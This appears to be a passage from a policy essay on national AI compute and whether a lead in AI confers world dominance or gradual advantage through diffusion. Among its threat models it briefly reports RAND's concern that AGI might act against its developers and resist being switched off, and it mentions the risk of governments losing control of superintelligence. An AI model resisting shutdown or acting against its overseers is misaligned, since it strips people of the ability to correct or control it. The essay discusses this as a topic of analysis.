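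Some companies in Paris are also pursuing alternatives to language models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs there because he thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure. The largest pledges came from abroad. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30–50 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, and Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, pledged €20 billion. The €109 billion would pay for about three gigawatts of capacity at the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

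Most of France's planned AI computing capacity is still to come. The large French sites in Epoch AI's 2025 list of AI clusters, including a one-gigawatt campus with Mistral as a user, were due to open in 2028. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects only about two gigawatts of AI data centres in all of Europe by the end of 2026, and most of today's are in the Nordic countries. France therefore probably has a few hundred megawatts at most. The clearest progress is on a smaller scale. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre south of Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer chips.

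In the forecast, France would catch up quickly, reaching 37% of Europe's AI compute by 2031, or nearly eight gigawatts, if companies build most of what they have announced. In *The Compute Coalition*, however, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expect France's gigawatt projects to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

France can at least power data centres. Nuclear plants generate about two-thirds of its electricity, and in 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, an average of 10 gigawatts. But cheap power matters less than opening on time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres in different countries and found that doubling the price of electricity would cost an American operator less than opening a year late. France's surplus is valuable mainly if it lets data centres connect sooner, and the government has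 accordingly chosen sites where it promises fast connections.

Who owns the machines also matters. In *AI supply chain country report*, a University of Cambridge study, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish what a country's companies supply from what happens on its territory, and warn that neither gives its government control. A campus near Paris with Emirati money and American chips would bring France jobs, tax revenue and some leverage, but it would do less for French independence than the same campus would if Mistral owned it.

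The French armed forces are committed to adopting AI. In 2024 the defence ministry set up its own AI agency, AMIAD, with a budget of about €300 million a year and a supercomputer for classified data at Mont-Valérien, a fort west of Paris. The navy has tested AI that sorts through underwater recordings, because its sonar picks up far more sound than its analysts can listen to. In January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement that gives the forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls.

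French governments have wanted an independent AI industry since Macron's first national strategy in 2018, which put €1.5 billion into research and training. The same desire for independence led France to build its own nuclear deterrent and fighter aircraft, and French leaders describe AI in similar terms. A shortage of skilled workers may limit these plans, however. The European think tank interface reports that France issued nearly 16% fewer visas to salaried workers in a single year, and sees the country's pool of international talent shrinking.

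### Germany

Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, was supposed to be Germany's rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, though only about a quarter was equity. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps firms and public agencies use AI models from any developer. Andrulis later stepped down as chief executive, and in April 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a larger Canadian company in a similar business. Aleph Alpha's main backer, the Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, supported the deal. German firms do better in narrower fields. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes some of the best-known image generators, and DeepL in Cologne is a leader in translation.

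Germany's largest public machine is JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich that opened in September 2025. It cost about €500 million, half from the European Union and half from German governments. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. It became the fastest supercomputer in Europe and the fourth fastest on the usual world ranking, but that ranking leaves out most of the machines that AI companies own. JUPITER has about 2% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and AI developers have to share it with climate scientists and physicists.

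Private investors are building AI computing capacity for industry. In early 2026, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia opened an "industrial AI cloud" in Munich, which cost about €1 billion and has up to 10,000 chips. Manufacturers can rent it to simulate factories, test designs and train robots on data they would rather not send abroad. Telekom said it would increase Germany's AI computing power by about 50%, which shows how little the country had before. The Schwarz Group is spending €11 billion on a data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, with room for up to 100,000 chips.

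More projects would probably follow if developers could get grid connections. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank Germany last among the countries they compare for data-centre competitiveness because it has the longest delays. Europe 2031 forecasts that Germany will have 9% of European AI compute by 2031, about a quarter of France's share. Disused industrial sites could help, since some already have grid connections of about a gigawatt. Germany is doing better on talent, and interface finds that a growing share of its AI professionals trained in the country.

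German government spending is having its greatest effect in defence. In March 2025 parliament exempted most military spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing, just as a group of young arms companies was looking for customers. The largest is Helsing in Munich, which raised €600 million in June 2025 at a valuation of about €12 billion. It makes the HX-2, an attack drone designed to keep track of its target when jamming cuts the link to its operator, and has agreed to supply 6,000 of them to Ukraine. In 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in trials of air combat beyond visual range, with a human pilot on board as a safeguard. Germany's own forces became customers later, in February 2026, when a parliamentary committee approved first orders of attack drones from Helsing and its rival Stark, worth somewhat under €300 million each.

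Germany's official strategy is mostly about using AI. The High-Tech Agenda of July 2025 aims for AI to generate 10% of the country's economic output by 2030. This is a sensible goal for a country with many manufacturers and no frontier developer, but it leaves German industry dependent on foreign models.

### What the European Union adds, and why Europe has so little compute

France and Germany pool some of their efforts through the European Union. The EU part-owns JUPITER and other supercomputers, and gives start-ups and researchers time on them. In 2025 the European Commission proposed building up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Nvidia makes enough chips for all five in about a month, based on Epoch's estimate of its 2026 production.

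The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. In July 2025 Mistral, ASML, Airbus and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and would hold them back. They may be right about the cost of compliance, but the act cannot have caused much of the shortage of data centres, because data centres serve every kind of model, including American ones.

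Europe 2031 puts the continent's share of world AI compute at roughly 5%, compared with about a quarter of world GDP. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Germany and France used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, and Epoch AI attributes their decline to the rise of big, mostly American technology companies. Those companies will spend some $670 billion on computing in 2026, and no European company has comparable profits to invest.

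They still build in Europe, but slowly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a year's delay to a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States costs more than $500 million, or over 5% of the data centre's total value. Long queues for permits and grid connections therefore do more harm than high electricity prices, and subsidies would have to be very large to make up for the delays.

In Europe 2031's optimistic scenario, a more ambitious policy could raise Europe's share to 15% by 2031. Chip factories are already running near full capacity, so most of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to the United States. Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

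### Seven other contenders

| Country | Strongest asset | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Researchers; Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London | American owners, cloud companies and chips |
| India | A huge supply of engineers and users | Foreign chips and frontier models |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Foreign AI chips and models |
| South Korea | Memory: SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM | Nvidia's processors |
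| Israel | Military AI, cybersecurity and chip design | American chips, arms and capital |
| Saudi Arabia | State money, energy and land | American export licences and foreign engineers |
| United Arab Emirates | State money and very fast construction | American export licences and partners |

Several of these countries have larger plans than most of Europe. Europe 2031 counts announced capacity of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Not all of it will be built. In June 2026 South Korea still had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. They rank the Emirates near the top for competitiveness, alongside the United States, but an 18-month delay caused by war in the Middle East would drop the country to fourth.

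Data centres are only one source of influence in AI. A country that makes an obscure but essential material may have more influence than one that has paid for a mediocre national chatbot. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design, grouped in 14 layers. American and Chinese companies are active in most or all of the layers. Most European countries have several positions in fewer layers, while Japan has a few positions in each of many layers. Governments often overlook such strengths. In the 117 policy documents that the study covers, about a third of all references concern just four elements: subsidies, standards, rules on hosting data, and national datasets. The documents never mention a third of the elements.

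Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that rising defence budgets could make the AI market multipolar, much as Cold War contracts helped to create Silicon Valley. It names Israel, South Korea, Britain, Ukraine and the EU as places where military and dual-use AI is growing. Helsing's rise is an example. But Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative, and its case is strongest for applications such as drone software, which a country can excel at without getting any closer to a frontier model.

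### Who could build a frontier model alone?

None of these countries could build an advanced AI system entirely on its own, and neither could the United States, which needs Taiwan's chip factories. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI individually. A fairer test is whether a country's own companies could build such a system with chips bought abroad.

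Of these contenders, France comes closest to the frontier. Mistral trains large models from scratch, and its new chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could do the same in about four, if its other users gave up their time. Europe therefore has enough computing power for a single large training run. Keeping up with the frontier is much harder, because developers also need computing power for many experiments before the final run and for serving customers afterwards, and they have to pay for it all again with the next generation of models.

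Britain has the researchers to compete, but Google owns DeepMind, the country's leading lab, and supplies its chips. The Emirates may soon have the computing power, but American companies will operate much of it, and the US government decides how many chips the country receives. South Korea has strong electronics companies and several teams that train their own models, and it might overtake France if it builds what it has announced. Germany has money and engineers, but none of its companies is trying to build a leading model. Some Russian companies are trying, but they could not get the chips they needed.

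## The view that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest

Some people expect AI to end the balance of power. In their view, the first state to build superintelligence could soon overpower all the others, and a country that came second by a few months might do little better than one that never tried. Only the United States and China have enough computing power to plausibly be first.

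### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a dominant power may also need to be safe from attack. Russia, for example, can threaten nuclear destruction but has not been able to dominate Ukraine.

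Bostrom was mainly writing about a single AI project, and he thought its chances of dominating depended on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. If that took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before its rivals had begun, but if it took decades, several projects would go through the change together.

In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on the book led by Katja Grace (2014) discussed how large the jump would have to be. One estimate was that a project with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this increase would give the project only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

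A state would need a far smaller jump in productivity than a start-up to match the output of the rest of the world. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so it would match all other countries combined if it became three times as productive while their output stayed the same. China would need to become about five times as productive. Even then, either country would still be a long way from ruling the rest of the world.

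The group also argued about historical examples. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, though they had help from local allies and from diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. The American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 is closer to the present case. One participant thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

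In any case, the United States did not try. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that humans are wary of risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, but that an artificial system might not be. A government could therefore leave a decisive advantage unused, although its rivals could hardly count on that.

### Those who want to race and those who fear the outcome

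In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for racing to build superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts tank losses at 31 for the coalition and more than 3,000 for Iraq.

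A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years, as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. A seven-month lead would be worth about six years, an unremarkable gap between two modern armies. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but only if AI improves so fast that those months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

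He concludes that "the United States must win". He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines and would never have to fear a coup or a revolt. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break out of it. But he wants a long lead so that the United States can slow down, perhaps by six months at a critical point, to make its systems safe.

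Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought electricity would limit the largest projects more than chips would, and that China had a reasonable chance of making enough chips within a few years. So far, chips have held China back more than he expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews the forecasts that had dates attached and finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy in general than on what governments would do.

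Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also fears what China could do with a lead, but he wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He proposes that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, that democracies then coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, and that they try to bring in authoritarian governments.

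Amodei's fear of China limits how much slowing he will accept. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slowed more, Chinese projects could pull ahead and be in a position to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". He therefore wants to restrict China's progress too. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such restrictions could significantly widen the American lead over "the next 3-5 years", when he expects AI to matter most in geopolitics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejected a complete pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

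China's foreign ministry objected to the September essay, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). An expert quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attributed Amodei's position to commercial interests. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors could not get chips. But Amodei is also asking for limits on his own company, which is harder to explain as self-interest.

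Some who worry about a Chinese lead want to go further than Amodei. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If that fails and Beijing is determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland and Aschenbrenner both think losing the race could be disastrous, but they recommend nearly opposite policies because they disagree about how much time safety requires and whether a deal is possible.

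### How better models would become power over other states

According to this argument, AI first speeds up AI research, then research in other fields, then industry, and finally weapons development and the work of intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how a lead in AI could grow. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its better models can then do more of the research. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, expects a similar cycle to make it increasingly hard for other countries to catch up.

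Whether the cycle speeds up or fades depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability also doubles the amount of research done per month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the tenth takes less than one. If each requires three times as much, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work. Amodei's account of 2026 fits the first case, but a few months of faster progress are too little evidence to tell how long it will last. A shortage of chips for experiments could also end the speed-up.

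The second step requires AI to be as useful in laboratories as it is in software. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and new materials. In the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But the respondents were AI researchers, and other sciences have delays that AI research does not, such as waiting for cells to grow or building a rocket before testing it.

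Industry is probably the slowest step. Robots would have to build factories that make more robots, and the factories would need minerals, electricity and land. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes 14 times as large in a decade, while one growing at 3% becomes only a third larger. But if the two start at the same size, the faster one is only about 26% larger after one year. A lead of a few months would therefore bring little industrial advantage unless it lasted or growth was far faster than 30% a year. China might also complete this step faster than the United States because of its lead in industrial robots.

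In the last step, armed forces and intelligence agencies have to put the technology to use before their rivals can counter it. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for a software update to drones already in service or a model that searches intercepted messages. A new kind of drone would take longer, and Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

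Some routes to domination don't need all four steps. A state with a model that could disable another country's armed forces by hacking them would need very little industry, so it could turn a short lead into power much faster than it could by building robot factories. All routes require the government to stay in control of its AI.

### What a seven-month lead would be worth

If two countries follow the same path and one is a fixed number of months behind, the leader's advantage is 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. For a lead of seven months, this gives:

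| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 5 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

A seven-month lead is therefore minor when capability doubles every 12 months but enormous when it doubles every month. The larger advantage takes time to develop. When the leader begins doubling its capability every month, it is only 1.5 times as capable as the follower, which is still doubling every 12 months. The ratio reaches 128 seven months later, when the follower also begins doubling every month. In the meantime, the follower could try to steal the leader's models, negotiate or attack.

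The calculation's main assumption is that the lag stays fixed in months, but theft could suddenly shorten it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or algorithms, or catch up through distillation. If theft cut the lag from seven months to one, the advantage at the fastest rate would fall from 128-fold to twofold.

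The lag could also grow. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The American lab's research might be only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. But if two labs started level and one worked 1.9 times as fast, it would be nearly 11 months ahead after a year. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its research for safety, because its advantage in compute would let it speed up again.

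AI capability also has no natural unit, so a model that is 128 times better by some measure does not give its owner 128 times as many missiles, and might not make its hackers 128 times as successful. If AI progress hit a limit, or the leader chose to stop, a follower seven months behind would catch up.

### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, separate two ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. They are the first two of five national security problems that Mitre (2025) presented to the Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*:

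- **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon and a large advantage from being first.
- **Systemic shifts:** AGI might change what makes countries powerful as their armed forces adopt it at scale.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons, such as malicious software.
- **Artificial entities:** AGI might act on its own and against its developers' intentions, and might even resist being switched off.
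- **Instability:** The pursuit of AGI might lead to an arms buildup or a pre-emptive attack, even if governments are wrong about what it can do.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. A country that had such a weapon even briefly might use it before anyone else caught up. But the victim could still respond with conventional or nuclear weapons, so the strike would not give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage unless it disabled those too.

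A systemic shift would be slower. For instance, AI might make it easier to find hidden forces, or make large numbers of cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones. The first country to build AGI would not necessarily benefit most. In the history of military innovation, Mitre says, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it. Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them better in 1940.

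Those who believe in a decisive strategic advantage mostly think it would come from wonder weapons, or from a systemic shift so fast that nobody else could adapt. Policies suited to one possibility can be bad for another. For example, a crash programme to build a wonder weapon first could make a rival more likely to attack. Mitre warned in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that easing one of the five problems could worsen another.

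### Is domination asserted or shown?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States should keep up with China, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. China could lead in robots while the United States led in cyber operations, and a lead in either might disappear with the next model. Having the best model also doesn't give a country the minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines that drones need. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes a sufficient lead would allow world domination, and proposes to test each route to domination separately.

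Other states would also resist. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out the objection that progress is usually continuous, so rivals are only slightly behind the leader and would form coalitions against it. A coalition against China would be much more effective than one against the United States, because it would include the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

The best evidence for this view comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic, the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure without building any factories. Better AI can therefore bring some kinds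 of power quickly. But Firefox's developers used the model to remove weaknesses, and neither the United States nor Anthropic came close to dominating anyone with it.

Aschenbrenner goes much further and thinks superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Nobody can settle this by experiment before superintelligence exists, and this uncertainty is also the best reply to Bauschard. If there is even a modest chance that one state could dominate the rest, governments have reason to plan for it, much as they plan for nuclear attacks they consider unlikely.

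A government can plan for the possibility that superintelligence would bring dominance without racing to build it. Bauschard questions the assumption that a government would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies unimportant. Aschenbrenner and Amodei take the risk of losing control seriously and want to use part of an American lead to reduce it. Lifland expects this to take longer than the lead would last, in which case winning the race would not give the United States an advantage it could safely use.

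## The view that power goes to the states that use AI most widely

Other writers expect AI to change the balance of power over decades, and to favour the countries that use it most widely. The fullest statement of this view is *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in frontier models matters much less than whether ordinary firms and government offices have people who can use the models well.

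### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries of their time. According to the theory, the country that invents first earns monopoly profits, invests them in further inventions and stays ahead until others learn to copy it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, traced dominance to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Governments that believe this spend heavily on research and try to stop their best technology from leaking out. In the 1980s many American officials feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would let it overtake the United States (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*).

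Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. Such technologies keep improving for a long time, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Their benefits take decades to arrive, because users have to change how they work. When American factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until about 1919, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York.

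Because the gains come from use, Ding considers a large number of competent engineers more decisive than a small number of brilliant ones. He told China Leadership Monitor that broad technical training fills shortages of skilled workers and helps the makers of a technology and the industries that use it share information.

A country with worse models could therefore gain more from AI if its firms use them more widely. Suppose one country's AI raises output by 50% wherever firms use it, but they use it in only 10% of the economy, so total output rises by 5%. If a rival's AI raises output by only 30% but its firms use it in 40% of the economy, the rival's total output rises by 12%.

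### Britain, America and Japan

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, which he and five other scholars discuss in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise in the first to its dominance of textiles and steam engines, while Ding attributes it to the spread of machinery through the rest of the economy. Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes where workers could attend evening lectures.

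In the late nineteenth century Germany had outstanding chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through one American industry after another. American firms also applied basic chemical processes more widely than German ones did. Ding concludes that a country can have the best scientists and the most exciting new industry without becoming the leading economy.

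Japan is the clearest counterexample to leading-sector theory. Japanese firms led several of the key industries of the 1980s, so under the theory Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

### How much can three cases prove?

Ding's three cases give his theory only limited support, because tossing a coin for each contest would pick all three winners one time in eight, and Ding knew the results before he wrote. They are better evidence against leading-sector theory, because Germany and Japan are counterexamples to it, and it takes fewer cases to disprove a rule than to establish one. Ding also has statistical evidence from a larger group of countries, but it covers the link between software engineering skills and the spread of computers,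 not whether that spread changes which country is most powerful.

Size is a rival explanation. By 1913 the United States had about 97 million people, far more than Germany or Britain, and a continent's land and minerals. David Kang, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head to match American total output. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He points out that in the early 1990s Japan's output per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%, while China's total output is now about 65% of the American level.

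Ding's two figures for Japan cannot come from the same measure. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per head would give it only about 43% of America's total output. The 71% figure for total output reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. The choice of measure matters even more for China, whose economy is smaller than America's at market rates but already larger after adjusting for prices. So Kang's objection still holds, and Japan's failure is weaker evidence about China than Ding suggests.

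Drezner objects that the theory is of little use unless people can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answers that researchers can estimate this by counting how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. The objection hardly matters for AI, since almost everyone in the debate agrees that AI has uses across the economy. It is harder to dismiss Drezner's other worry, that few politicians will have much reason to prepare for a change in power if it begins decades before anyone can see it.

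### Armies have to adopt AI too

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, makes a similar argument about armed forces in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far a military has to reorganise to use it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and mainly wanted planes to spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to do the same and failed. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European army could get railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them.

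Horowitz expected armies to adopt AI easily where it helped people do their existing jobs. His example was Project Maven, an American programme that analysed drone footage and threatened nobody's status. He expected more resistance to swarms of cheap drones, which might replace expensive aircraft and the pilots who fly them. The American military had already declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself.

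Maven's later record supports his view. Späth reports that in tests about 20 people using its successor, the Maven Smart System, matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At its peak during the 2026 campaign against Iran, the system processed about as much text in a day as 80,000 heavy civilian users of AI. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, so this use is substantial but far from universal. Political disputes can also interrupt the military's use of AI. Segal notes that while Anthropic's Claude was supporting the operations in Iran, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

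Horowitz also considers how AI spreads between countries, as opposed to within them. If armies can adapt civilian AI, many countries will catch up quickly and being first will bring little advantage. If the best military AI needs secret research or very expensive computing, the richest states will pull further ahead. Open-weight models help civilian AI spread between countries, but a country that downloads one still needs people who can use it well.

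### Why institutions are slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. In slides on the essay, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the process into four steps. Developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Better models speed up only some of these steps. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In law and some sciences, competition may cancel out the gains, since opposing lawyers who each write twice as many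 documents do not settle their dispute any sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the usual evidence that AI is spreading at record speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. (More than a billion people now use AI.) Most American doctors said in a 2024 survey that they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

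Their most striking figure is less convincing. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT select the model automatically, and use rose sharply. Much of the delay therefore came from product design, which a company could fix far faster than a government can rebuild air traffic control.

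### Who is using AI most?

Official surveys do not clearly show which states use AI most widely, and the most comparable figures date from 2025. The US Census Bureau found that about 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2025, up from less than 4% two years earlier. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the figure for European firms at 20%. In 2024 it was about 20% in Germany and 10% in France. Europe's apparent lead probably means little, because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and asks about a broader range of AI tools.

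A larger share of people use generative AI in some smaller countries than in either great power. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used it in the second half of 2025, against 44% in France, 28% in the United States and about 16% in China. The Chinese figure is doubtful because Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products, which are a poor guide to the use of Chinese apps. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users in June 2025, about 37% of the population.

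High use of AI will not make the Emirates a great power, because Ding's theory is about countries that are already large. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China because it has more software engineers spread across its economy and more firms already using digital tools. He thinks Washington worries too much about inventions leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would be self-destructive because they add to America's supply of AI engineers.

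The case for China rests on government direction and manufacturing. Beijing has set very high targets for AI use and, according to Segal, has a comprehensive plan to move civilian technology into the armed forces. China also installs far more industrial robots than the United States. On this evidence, the United States probably leads in office work and software, and China in factories. Which lead matters more depends on how soon AI becomes as useful for physical work as it is for writing code.

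### Could AI spread itself?

The main objection to the diffusion view is that AI, unlike electricity, might be able to install itself. An AI that could do everything a skilled remote worker does could read a firm's manuals, connect itself to the firm's software and learn the job. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers in the roundtable, ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers.

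If AI systems could do the work of engineers, they would undermine Ding's theory at its most important point, because countries would get the skills along with the technology. A country short of engineers could run as many artificial ones as its chips allowed. The United States has six or seven times as much compute as China, so it could run six or seven times as many if the models were equally efficient. Middle powers would suffer most. They hope that using AI well will count for as much as inventing it, but Segal warns that they may never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

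Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the barriers are outside the technology. A more capable AI doctor still cannot prescribe drugs until the law allows it. They also doubt that developers can build an AI of this kind in a laboratory, because it would need to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will happen within 2 to 10 years and that the resulting models will make the supposed limits irrelevant.

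Their reply is more convincing for hospitals, courts and schools than for AI research, hacking and weapons design, where a few organisations do most of the work and a government can waive many of its own rules. A state could gain a great deal of power from these fields while most of its economy barely changed. Horowitz would answer that no country stays militarily superior for long without a strong economy, but a state with a large enough advantage could use it at once.

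### What each side expects by 2030

Ding told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, that he did not expect significant productivity gains before 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to remain gradual well after that, and think humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

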